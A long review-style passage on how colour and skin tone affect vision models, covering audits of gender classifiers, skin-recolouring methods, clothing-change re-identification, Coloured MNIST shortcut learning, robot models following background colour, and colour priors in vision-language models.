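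They assembled a close copy of the parliamentary dataset, with 1,204 photographs, and tested IBM's Watson classifier as it was in August 2018. Watson scores each face from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means "male". It classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women correctly, compared with 98.5% of lighter-skinned women, 99.3% of darker-skinned men and 99.5% of lighter-skinned men. It misclassified about 37 of the 212 darker-skinned women.

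Muthukumar and colleagues found that light and dark skin in these photographs differed almost entirely in luminance and had similar values on the two colour measures. So they changed only luminance, in two ways.

The simpler method, luminance mode-shift, finds the most common luminance among the skin pixels and subtracts it from the desired value. It then adds the difference to the picture's luminance and clips the result to the range 0 to 255. This takes milliseconds, which made it practical to produce many versions of each face.

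The more elaborate method, optimal transport, replaces the whole distribution of skin luminances with a target distribution, changing the picture as little as possible. In effect, it ranks the skin pixels from darkest to lightest and gives each one the luminance at the same rank in the target. The results look more realistic, but each took up to a minute to compute, so the study used only ten target images.

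They lightened the darker-skinned women and darkened the lighter-skinned women, then compared each woman's original score with the average score of her altered versions.

| Change | Women | Score moved by at most 0.1 | Change in the answer | 95% interval for the average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightened, mode-shift | 212 | 86.6% | 5 corrected | −0.013 to 0.015 |
| Lightened, optimal transport | 212 | 76.6% | 9 corrected | −0.071 to −0.003 |
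| Darkened, mode-shift | 296 | 96.3% | 0 newly wrong | −0.010 to 0.001 |
| Darkened, optimal transport | 296 | 92.1% | 2 newly wrong | −0.035 to 0.016 |

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on the classifier's decisions.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The small average changes are weaker evidence than they seem. Watson had already classified about 175 of the 212 darker-skinned women correctly, mostly with extreme scores, so lightening could hardly improve their results. The more relevant group is the 37 or so whom it got wrong. Lightening corrected 9 of them with optimal transport, or about 24%, and 5 with mode-shift, or about 14%. (The paper's analysis of hair length counts 33 errors, which would make these shares slightly larger.)

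Nine corrections would raise accuracy from 82.5% to 86.8%, closing about a quarter of the 16-point gap with lighter-skinned women. This gain is an upper limit because the paper doesn't report how many women Watson got wrong only after lightening. The interval for optimal transport also excludes zero. If the differences are new scores minus old ones, lightening moved the average score slightly towards "female".

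The darkening results support the paper's conclusion better. If dark skin alone caused the gap, darkening the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women should have produced roughly 47 new errors, but it produced two at most. Skin luminance therefore can't be the main cause by itself. It may still matter for some women whose other features already make the classifier less certain. Lightening the skin hardly changed Watson's scores for the women it had classified as male with scores above 0.9.

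Mode-shift is also a poor test of skin colour because it calculates the change from the skin pixels but adds it to every pixel in the picture. Suppose the skin has a luminance of 80, the hair 30 and a white collar 230. Adding 70 gives 150 for the skin, 100 for the hair and 255, the maximum, for the collar. The skin is still 50 steps lighter than the hair. The result looks more like the same woman in an overexposed photograph than a woman with lighter skin, and much of the change would not affect a classifier that is robust to exposure.

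The definition of optimal transport constrains only the skin's luminance, so it is the better test, and it had the larger effect. But copying a whole distribution also copies the target's contrast. If the target face has softer lighting, the method flattens the shadows that show the shape of the cheeks and nose, which could cause some of the changes in score.

### Hair, lips and facial structure

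Muthukumar and colleagues then compared results by hair length. Watson correctly classified 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women in the dataset, at 72% compared with 46%. These figures imply that if only 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, Watson's accuracy for them would have been about four points higher, which is roughly the largest gain that lightening could have achieved.

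To remove hair altogether, they cropped the photographs to the face and trained new classifiers. The gap remained. One classifier, based on features from IBM, was right for 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women.

Finally, they trained a simple network and looked for the smallest part of each face that was enough for the network to label the face "female" or "male". For women, these parts included the eyes, the cheekbones and lips that looked pink or red. Many of the training pictures showed celebrities wearing make-up, so lip colour could have become a shortcut. Recolouring only the lips would test this, but neither lightening method does, because both leave the two colour measures unchanged.

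More balanced training data may not be enough to close the gap. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, trained five networks on a collection with a more even mix of seven racial groups. All five were least accurate for Black women, averaging 74.9%, although most were about 91% accurate overall. Krishnan and colleagues suggest differences in facial structure as the cause, but their comparison between groups can't separate the effect of structure from that of skin colour.

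### Recolouring only the skin

*The Skin-Restricted Reinhard Transform* (KP, 2026) presents a newer method that avoids brightening the whole picture. KP developed it for catalogue photographs, where a company may want to show the same clothes on models with different skin tones. The method finds skin with a program that recognises 29 kinds of body part, clothing and accessory, so it doesn't mistake sand or a pink shirt for skin just because the colours are similar.

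The method works on the three scales of CIELAB. For lightness, it uses a simple shift:

new lightness = old lightness − average lightness of the skin + average lightness of the reference skin

The method matches the skin's average on the two colour scales to that of the reference skin and limits how much the spread can change. It leaves the colours of clothing, eyes and teeth unchanged.

KP tested the method on the hands, arms, legs and feet in nine photographs, with three reference tones. On average, the skin kept 97% of its original contrast in lightness. Matching the whole distribution of each channel, as optimal transport does for luminance, preserved only 48%. At the strength used for catalogues, the method changed pixels outside the skin by an average of 0.69 steps out of 255. The older method that it adapts, applied to the whole picture, changed the pixels around the limbs by 57.5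 steps.

This removes the main flaw of mode-shift, since the hair, clothes and background stay the same. KP's reference tones differ on the two colour scales as well as in lightness, so the method makes a fuller change than one that alters only luminance.

The method isn't yet ready to use as a test for face classifiers. KP used only eleven photographs and ran no classifier on the results. The method also applies only 30% of the change in skin colour to the lips and eyebrows, so darkening the skin alters how strongly the lips stand out. This is a problem if the classifier uses lips to recognise women.

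Keeping the contrast constant may not be realistic either. Darker pigment reduces the light from every part of a matt surface by the same proportion, which brings the light and dark areas closer together in CIELAB. Going from KP's light reference tone (lightness 77.6) to the deep one (39.6) should reduce the contrast to about 59% of the original. A face that keeps 97% of its contrast would be more harshly shaded than a real one, although shiny highlights on real skin complicate the comparison. The difference is minor for small changes in tone.

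A researcher could repeat the 2018 experiment by using this method to lighten and darken the same faces, and then making a control version in which only the background changes by the same amount. It would also be important to report separately how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

### Matching faces without colour

Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) found in *What's color got to do with it?* that colour contributes almost nothing to face recognition.

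They first tested two matchers, a published one trained on colour photographs and a commercial one. Each matcher scored the similarity of every pair of photographs, once in colour and once in greyscale. The colour and greyscale scores had a correlation of about 0.97 for the published matcher and 0.96 for the commercial one. The scores also clustered around the line where colour and greyscale scores are equal, which is evidence against a uniform drop that a correlation would not show. The pattern was the same for Black and white men and women.

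They then trained new networks on either colour or greyscale photographs and tested both kinds on colour photographs. ResNet-18's average accuracy on five standard tests was 96.38% after colour training and 96.13% after greyscale training, a small but statistically reliable difference. The much deeper ResNet-101 averaged 97.45% after colour training and 97.48% after greyscale training. With a different training objective, ResNet-101 still scored 0.35 and 0.16 percentage points lower on two harder tests after greyscale training.

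Bhatta and colleagues removed black-and-white photographs from the training data before the main comparison, so these can't explain the result. The networks might otherwise have learned from them to ignore colour. In three popular collections, between 34% and 60% of the people had at least one black-and-white photograph.

A better explanation is that skin colour varies too much between photographs of the same person. Bhatta and colleagues took ten photographs each of 200 people and averaged the colour of the facial skin in each photograph. They then checked whether each photograph's closest match in skin colour showed the same person. With only a few people in the comparison, it did so more often than chance, but the match rate approached chance as they added people. Colour was therefore a poor predictor of identity in the training data, so learning it would have helped the networks little.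 Bhatta and colleagues note that colour could be more useful if every photograph had the same lighting and background.

Another experiment reduced a network's first layer from 64 filters to one. The remaining filter learned to combine red, green and blue in nearly the proportions used for greyscale conversion, and accuracy barely changed.

These results are good evidence that face matchers don't rely on hue. They are much weaker evidence about whether skin tone affects accuracy, because greyscale photographs still show whether skin is light or dark. Bhatta and colleagues found the same differences between demographic groups in greyscale as in colour, and suggest that factors beyond skin tone may be responsible. But if light and dark skin differ mainly in luminance, as Muthukumar and colleagues found, greyscale conversion preserves most of that difference.

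*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a more direct test, which compared pairs of photographs of different Black men. Some pairs were so similar that a matcher might confuse the men, while others had ordinary similarity scores. If darker skin caused false matches, it should have been more common among the confusing pairs. The skin-tone ratings were nearly the same in both groups, with type V the most common. This is evidence against a strong effect of skin tone, at least from about type III to type VI. Hardly any of the photographs were rated I or II.

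### One person, several skin tones

The same overview shows how unreliable a skin-tone rating can be. Its researchers used a program to rate 150 police-style photographs, each of a Black man or woman against a standard grey background. Most of the original photographs were rated from I to III. Overexposure had made the skin look lighter, and after the researchers corrected the colours so that the background was the right grey, most ratings fell between III and V.

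The problem is worse in photographs without a known grey background. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,564 people on the Monk scale, which has ten tones from light to dark. They warn that someone with tone 10 can look like tone 3 under intense light. On a sample of 1,000 people, their annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time.

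They also found that programs for rating skin tone can appear far more accurate than they are. When photographs of the same people appeared in both the training and test data, a method based on colour statistics reached 88.9% accuracy, with each of the ten tones weighted equally. On people who were not in the training data, it reached 16.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to recognise particular people or photo sessions rather than skin tone.

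With the people kept separate, their best model, a vision transformer, scored 44.9% when given the whole picture and 40.9% when given only the skin. Matias and colleagues suggest that the surroundings help the model allow for the lighting. They acknowledge that the surroundings could also provide shortcuts, but maps of the model's attention mostly highlighted the face and nearby skin.

Such errors matter for any audit that sorts photographs by apparent skin tone. If a nudity filter makes more mistakes on people rated as light-skinned, some of them may have been rated that way because they were in bright light. Recolouring the skin in the same photograph avoids this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to know the person's true tone.

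### Recognising people after they change clothes

Clothing is a much stronger colour cue than skin in person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. The face is often too small or blurred to help. A red coat is strong evidence of identity over a few minutes, but the next day its owner may be wearing a grey jacket and someone else may be wearing red.

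The program compares a picture of someone with a gallery of pictures. Researchers measure its rank-1 accuracy, which is how often the gallery picture it ranks as most similar shows the same person.

In *Person Re-identification by Contour Sketch under Moderate Clothing Change*, Yang, Wu and Zheng (2019) created the PRCC dataset to compare how accurately models recognise people in the same clothes and in changed clothes. It contains 33,698 pictures of 221 people from three cameras. Each person wore the same clothes in front of cameras A and B, but different clothes in front of camera C. The test set contains 71 people, so a random guess would be right about 1.4% of the time.

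Yang and colleagues expected body shape to be more reliable than clothing colour, so they trained a network on contour sketches made from the pictures. The sketches keep the main outlines but remove colour and most texture. The table compares the rank-1 accuracy, in per cent, of the sketch-trained network with that of two networks that use colour pictures. HA-CNN was a standard re-identification network at the time. CAL, from *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (Gu, Chang and colleagues, 2022), was trained to avoid features that reveal which clothes a person is wearing.

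| Network | Input | Same clothes | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-CNN | Colour pictures | 82.5 | 21.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Contour sketches | 64.2 | 34.4 |
| CAL | Colour pictures | 100 | 55.2 |

HA-CNN lost about 61 percentage points when people changed clothes, while the sketch network lost about 30. The sketch network did worse than HA-CNN when clothes stayed the same but better when they changed, as you would expect if colour helps in the first case and misleads in the second. CAL uses colour pictures and did better than both in each condition, so removing colour isn't necessary for handling changed clothes, but it still failed on nearly half of the pictures with changed clothes. These results date from 2019 to 2022, and newer networks probably do better.

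The pictures with changed clothes also came from another camera on another day, so the drop in accuracy may reflect differences in lighting and in how people stood, as well as reliance on clothing.

Shu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Guided Pixel Sampling for Cloth-Changing Person Re-Identification*, changed the clothes artificially instead. They filled the regions showing each person's upper clothes and trousers with pixels from other people's clothes, and kept the original identity label. A model trained on these pictures reached a rank-1 accuracy of 65.8% on PRCC with changed clothes. The same swaps would also make a good test, because the face, pose, camera and background stay the same.

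### Separating colour from cut

A real change of clothes alters colour, pattern and cut together. Someone who swaps a long red coat for a short blue jacket also shows more of their legs and has a different outline at the hips. If a network then fails to recognise that person, the change in colour or the change in shape could be responsible.

Colour isn't the whole explanation, because the sketch network never saw any colour and still lost 30 points. Some of that loss probably comes from the different outline of the new clothes, and some from the change of camera and day. Contour sketches remove the colour of clothing but keep its cut, such as the length of a coat.

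Swapping the pixels within the outline of a coat changes its colour and pattern but keeps its length and shape. Isolating colour requires keeping the pattern and folds too, which the experimenter can do by recolouring the coat with a mask and leaving its lightness unchanged. Measuring the effect of cut requires photographs taken with the same camera on the same day, showing the same person in different clothes of the same colour, such as a long red coat and a short red jacket.

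The experimenter can then compare the drop in accuracy when the coat is recoloured blue with the drop when the red jacket replaces it. The result also depends on who else is in the gallery. If nobody else wears blue, recolouring the coat only removes a useful clue, but if several people do, it also points to the wrong person. A fair test should therefore include some people whose clothes match the new colour.

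## Training on data where colour gives away the answer

Experimenters who test a trained network on recoloured photographs usually don't know how well colour predicted the label in its training data. They can instead build training data in which colour predicts the label to a known degree, train a network on it, and test it on pictures where that relationship no longer holds. If nothing else differs between the training and test pictures, any large drop in accuracy must come from the network's reliance on colour.

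### Coloured MNIST

The best-known example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and processed each picture in three steps:

- Label it 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
- Flip that label with a probability of 25%.
- Colour the digit red if the label is now 1 and green if it is 0, but use the opposite colour with a probability of 20% in one training set, 10% in another and 90% in the test set.

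The flips deliberately make some labels wrong, so the digit's shape matches the final label only 75% of the time. The colour is based on the final label and matches it 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set.

A rule based only on colour therefore averages 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test, while one based only on shape scores 75% in both. Combining the two doesn't improve training accuracy over colour alone. In 10,000 training pictures, colour and shape indicate different labels about 3,250 times, and colour is right in 2,125 of those cases. Always following colour is the most accurate rule for the training data, so ordinary training rewards a network for learning it.

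The table compares these rules with the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Rule or network | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale copies | 73.5 | 73.0 |

A network that merely found the test pictures confusing would get about 50% right, the same as guessing. To score only 17.1%, the network must be following a cue that now indicates the wrong answer, so this score is much stronger evidence of reliance on colour than a drop to 50% would be. The greyscale network's score shows that the digits were not too hard to read.

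The ordinary network didn't follow colour alone, though. Its training accuracy is above 85%, which no rule based on colour and shape can reach, so it must have memorised some individual pictures. Its test accuracy is also above the 10% that following colour alone would give. If the network gained that extra accuracy only by sometimes choosing shape over colour, it followed shape in about one in nine of the test pictures where the two disagreed.

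### Penalising a cue whose reliability changes

Invariant risk minimization uses the one sign in the training data that colour is untrustworthy, which is that its reliability differs between the two training sets. The right level of confidence in a cue, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 for colour in one set and ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 in the other. For shape it is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 in both. The method adds a penalty for each training set:

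total = loss + λ × (slope of the loss when all scores are scaled up slightly)²

The slope is zero if the network's confidence is right for that set. A shape-only network can achieve this in both sets at once, but a colour-only network cannot. At 1.73, for example, the value that suits 85% reliability, it is overconfident in one set and underconfident in the other. The slopes are then about +0.087 and −0.087, and each penalty is 0.0075 before weighting. According to *Fishr* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues used a weight λ of about 91,257, chosen by a random search over 50 trials. This weight raises the penalty to nearly 700, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.42 for the colour rule and 0.56 for the shape rule.

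The method has a mixed record on other versions of the task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a different colouring scheme and found the method no better than ordinary training, while greyscale worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes further failures, including some where colour was the stable cue and shape was not. Newer methods do better in some respects. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a worst-case error of about 25%, which is the best a shape rule can do, and *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) roughly matches the original method without needing the training data split into separate sets.

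Training on greyscale images beat Arjovsky's method on the original task, but it requires knowing beforehand that colour is irrelevant. In the versions of the task where colour is the stable cue, converting the images to greyscale would remove the information the model should use.

### How reliable the colour has to be

The drop to 17.1% depends heavily on the flipped labels, which make shape a less reliable predictor of the label than colour. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) includes a version without flipped labels, in which colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in training and 15% in the test. An ordinarily trained network scored 82.8% with the reversed colours and 91.2% in greyscale. The reversed colours lowered accuracy somewhat, but the network mostly used shape.

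In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) also left the labels correct. They made colour agree with the label in 95% of training images and half of test images. Their small network scored about 92% on this test, compared with over 98% on ordinary MNIST. If it classified nearly all the images with the expected colour correctly, it must have got about 85% of the others right.

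Results are much worse when colour gives away the class in every training picture. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, gave each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 its own tint. A ResNet18 trained on these pictures scored 16.5% when the tints no longer gave the answer, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The same design scored 94.8% when trained and tested on ordinary CIFAR-10. The tinted training pictures still showed the objects' shapes, but the network had learned little about them.

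The exceptions probably explain the difference. A network that follows colour on the correctly labelled digits still gets 5% or 15% of its training pictures wrong, and it can reduce those errors only by learning shape or memorising pictures. When the colours match perfectly, the network can avoid these errors using colour alone, so training doesn't force it to learn anything else.

Experiments with an added texture show a similar pattern. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* laid a texture over CIFAR-10 pictures, varied how often it matched the class in training, and tested classifiers on pictures whose texture belonged to another class. Average accuracy fell from 56.9% when the texture matched the class in 10% of training pictures, the rate expected by chance, to 50.8% at 50%, 44.9% at 75% and 11.4% at 100%. The paper tested no rates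 between 75% and 100%, so it is unclear where in that range the steep drop begins.

Hair colour is a more natural example. Gowda and colleagues selected photographs of celebrities so that most blond people in the training data were women and most others were men, then trained a network to classify gender. The network was right for 94.7% of men who weren't blond and 92.2% of blonde women, but for only 56.4% of blond men and 27.7% of women who weren't blonde. The last figure is again well below chance. However, the photographs show different people, so hairstyle or make-up may account for some of the errors.

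### Why networks learn colour early

In Coloured MNIST, a network can detect a digit's colour with a single unit in its first layer. The network receives each picture as two grids of 14 × 14 numbers, one for red and one for green, and the digit appears in only one of them. The unit can add up the red grid and subtract the sum of the green one, which gives a positive number for red digits and a negative number for green ones. Every pixel of the pen stroke contributes to this result. Recognising the digit is harder because the same pixel may belong to a 3 or an 8, so the network has to learn which combinations of pixels matter.

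Lim and colleagues analysed how such differences affect the speed of learning. In the simplified theory they use, the error connected with each pattern in the data shrinks exponentially:

remaining error = initial error × e^(−learning rate × eigenvalue × time)

The eigenvalue measures how strongly the pattern drives changes in the network's output. If the learning rate times the eigenvalue is 0.1 for colour and 0.01 for shape, then after 30 steps the error connected with colour has fallen to 5% of its initial value, while the error connected with shape is still at 74%. For networks without nonlinear units, Lim and colleagues proved that patterns shared by larger groups of training pictures tend to have larger eigenvalues. A planted colour is shared by most of its class, which tends to give it a larger eigenvalue.

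In another experiment, Lim and colleagues marked digits with a patch in the corner and enlarged it from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels. The larger the patch, the more closely the shortcut matched the patterns the network learns fastest. A colour that fills the whole object or background should be even easier to learn.

Learning colour early also slows the learning of shape. With the usual loss function, a picture's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. At the start of training on two classes, this value is 0.5. Once the network can use colour alone to assign the correct label a probability of 0.85, the value falls to 0.15, so the picture has less than a third of its original influence on further learning.

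*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found in a simple experiment that networks needed far more passes through the training data to learn symbols than to learn simpler cues, and that they favoured the simpler cue when both were equally present. When the experimenters added false examples of the simpler cue, the networks began to use the symbols too.

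Researchers disagree about how much the network's design contributes to shortcut learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) concludes that a network can favour an easily learned feature over a more reliable one, and that this bias is inevitable in a simple nonlinear network but absent from a linear one. Lim and colleagues found that linear networks take shortcuts too. They point out that the earlier theory assumes pictures in the same group vary very little, which isn't true of real collections.

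Networks don't always favour colour over other cues. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested networks trained on images in which every cue predicted the label equally well. On simple drawn shapes, the networks followed colour almost exclusively, but on photographs of faces no cue dominated to that extent. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found that models trained on ImageNet matched new objects by shape more than by colour, although the strength of this preference varied greatly between copies that differed only in their random starting point. These models may have learned to favour shape because many of the objects they learned to recognise vary in colour.

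### What a network keeps and what it loses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined what happens inside a network when several cues are available. They generated 100,000 pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name the shape, the texture or the colour. After training, they froze each network and trained a simple classifier, called a decoder, to read all three properties from the network's later layers. A decoder's accuracy measures whether the information is still present in an easily readable form, not whether the network uses it.

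Even before training, when the networks' weights were random, decoders could identify colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. They were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture. Training a network on one property raised decoding accuracy for that property, unless it was already perfect. It lowered accuracy for the other two compared with the untrained network, but not to chance.

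Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties match the label every time. When these were colour and shape, decoders could recover colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but did much worse on shape. In two of its layers, shape was harder to decode than before training, even though it was a perfect guide to the label. When the two properties were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode.

When only one property was perfectly reliable, the other usually became harder to read or stayed the same, even if it matched the label fairly often. This fits the results on correctly labelled digits, where networks mostly used shape, which was fully reliable.

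However, networks don't always rely most on the more reliable cue. In a further experiment, a network learned from strings of 32 ones and zeros that contained an easy pattern and a difficult one. It relied more on the easy pattern when that pattern predicted the right answer 80% of the time and the difficult one did so 90% of the time. This is direct evidence about which cue a network uses, but because the inputs were strings of numbers, the result may not apply to colour and shape in the same proportions.

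### A yellow gem or a red line

A network may also learn only part of a colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents (programs that learn by trial and error) to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. Most of the 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, strongly preferred the gem, so they seemed to have learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines.

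When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. This may reflect which colour channel an agent uses rather than a preference for shape, because pure yellow consists of full red and full green. An agent that detects its goal through the green channel can find a green line as easily as a yellow one, while an agent that uses the red channel will ignore the green line and go to the yellow gem. To test this explanation, the researchers measured each agent's preference between a green and a red line. This preference, which indicates the channel an agent uses, accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line.

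Which channel a network relied on depended on chance, because the training did not determine it. Test results from one network may therefore be a poor guide to another trained in the same way.

### Whether pre-training protects larger models

Most current models start from weights learned on a large general image collection, which could make them less vulnerable to misleading colours. Lim and colleagues tested this with photographs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs had dark fur. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch depended on fur colour, whereas one pre-trained on ImageNet depended more on the animal itself. But ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the pre-trained network had learned the task before it saw the misleading colours. Pre-training may help less with objects that it didn't include.

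A classifier built on good pre-trained features can still learn a shortcut. The texture experiments on CIFAR-10 used fixed features from several networks, including DINOv2 and a version of CLIP, and average accuracy still fell to 11.4% when the texture always matched the answer. Models can also quickly lose protection they gained earlier in training. Two CNNs first trained on pictures with an uninformative texture scored 30.5% on pictures whose texture conflicted with the answer. After one more pass through data in which texture gave away the answer, they scored 4.7%.

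Gowda and colleagues used a pre-trained language model to guide the ResNet18's training in two ways, but the better one raised accuracy on the tinted pictures only from 16.5% to 18.5%. This guidance helped much more with hair colour, where accuracy for women who weren't blonde rose from 27.7% to 53.8%.

The clearest tests on large models involve robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several such models in a simulator to put a cube on a mat to the left or right, as instructed. In training, the background was always brown for "left" and white for "right". In the test, they also swapped the backgrounds and measured how often, as a percentage, the robot attempted the task that matched the background instead of the instruction.

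| Model | Success, usual background | Success, swapped background | Followed the background when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA without pre-trained action weights | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA-V1 (older vision-language part) | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| π0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 0 | 100 |

Four of the five models ignored the instruction whenever it conflicted with the background. The exception, SmolVLA, never followed the background, but it still failed in 95% of the swapped trials, so the unfamiliar combination must have disrupted it in some other way. Pre-training on robot movements seems to have helped SmolVLA, since the copy without it followed the background every time. But π0 and π0.5 also had such pre-training and did no better than that copy.

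On a real robot, models followed a smaller colour cue less often than a larger one. Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 to place a cup that was always green for "right" and purple for "left". With the cups swapped, SmolVLA never followed the colour and SmolVLA-V1 did so in 7 of 40 trials. When a blue towel also lay in the background for "left", SmolVLA did so in 11 trials and SmolVLA-V1 in 40. This fits the idea that cues covering more of the picture are easier to learn, but the towel added an object and a texture as well as a colour, and the researchers trained only one copy of each model per condition.

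### Planted rules and real data

These experiments show that a network can take a colour shortcut, and at what correlation it does so. They can't show how often ordinary training data contain such a shortcut. Planted colours are usually more uniform than natural ones, and in the most dramatic cases they predict the label without exception or more reliably than shape does. The tests can also be unusually harsh. In the Coloured MNIST test, colour indicates the wrong answer nine times out of ten, a reversal that is unlikely when a vehicle classifier moves to a new city.

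Some real data has colour rules that are nearly as strict. In the skin photographs, for example, only benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them. But most natural colour cues are weaker. Many taxis are the same yellow as school buses, so a network trained on both has to learn something besides colour to tell them apart.

A researcher could measure how well colour predicts class in a dataset by training a classifier on only the average colour of each object and counting its errors in each class. An ordinary network would be most likely to rely on colour for classes with very few errors. The researcher can find out whether it does by recolouring the objects of those classes in the test images.

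## Questioning vision-language models about recoloured pictures

Most vision-language models have two main parts. An image encoder, often CLIP or a similar network, turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, and a language model combines these with the question to produce an answer. The language model has also learned from text, so it can associate strawberries with red and school buses with yellow whatever colours the picture shows.

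A vision-language model can over-rely on colour, as the image classifiers do, by using it to answer a question on which it has little bearing. For example, it may judge a photograph to be old because it is grey. It can also commit nearly the opposite error, making too little use of the colour in the picture. Asked the colour of a purple school bus, it may answer "yellow" from memory.

### "This strawberry" and "most strawberries"

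In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a dataset that sets the colour a model has learned to associate with an object against the colour shown in the picture. They collected objects with a typical colour and found a photograph of each on a white background. To choose a wrong colour, they asked a vision-language model what colours the object was likely to have and picked one of the five least likely common colours, avoiding near matches such as orange for red. They used a region mask to change the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. This gave 575 pairs of pictures, such as a red strawberry and a blue one.

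They asked three open models, each with about seven billion weights, what colour "this" strawberry is and what colour "most" strawberries are. For the blue strawberry, the right answers are "blue" and "red". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | "This", natural colour | "This", recoloured | "Most", natural colour | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
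| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The models seldom answered from memory when the question was about the object in the picture. Recolouring lowered their accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points, and the errors typically involved similar shades, such as gold and orange. Accuracy fell by 40 to 46 points when the question was what colour most strawberries are. After seeing a picture of one blue strawberry, the models often answered that most strawberries are blue, so in these cases the visible colour overrode what they had learned.

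*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports much lower scores on pictures that defy common sense. In a test that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, most models named the object's colour correctly only about 30% of the time. The paper suggests that remembered colours interfered or that the models attached a colour to the wrong object. The pictures in Visual CounterFact show one object on a white background, so there is little else to confuse it with. The higher scores on that test are some evidence for the second explanation, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

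Editing the pictures can also cause errors. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) recolours animals with an image generator, and 120 of its 135 recoloured pictures passed the quality checks. The experimenters also had the generator redraw photographs without changing the colours. This is a useful control because the redrawn and recoloured pictures both carry the generator's traces and differ mainly in colour.

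### Naming a colour that isn't there

Newer models show clearer evidence of answering from memory. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B on black-and-white line drawings of 220 objects and 25 plain shapes. They filled between 0% and 100% of each drawing with a single colour, which for the objects was either the usual colour or a wrong one. They then asked the models what colour the object in the image was. They also asked 173 people the same question about a sample of the drawings.

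When none of the drawing was coloured, people and Claude Opus 4.6 never named a colour, but the other four models did in 15% to 25% of cases. Those four never named a colour for the plain shapes, so the colours must have come from what the models associated with the objects.

Partly coloured drawings misled all five models. When a fifth of an object had its usual colour, every model named that colour for most objects, while about 70% of people's answers were still "white". People chose from three buttons, one marked "white", which may have made that answer easier for them.

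Nemitz and colleagues also asked how much of an object must be coloured before it should be called by that colour, and checked whether later answers followed this rule. For objects with a strong usual colour, GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one example it set the limit at 50%, described the apple as mostly white, and still answered "red". The models could estimate the coloured area accurately, so errors in perception don't explain the contradiction. People also departed from their rules, setting limits of 52% to 60% on average but switching to the colour's name at about 26% to 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured.

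### The usual colour in a greyscale picture

A remembered colour could come from the language model or from the image encoder. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested five encoders on their own. Two of them, CLIP and SigLIP, learned from captions. The others were DINOv2, Swin-V2 and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The researchers gathered pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one usual colour out of ten, and converted them to greyscale.

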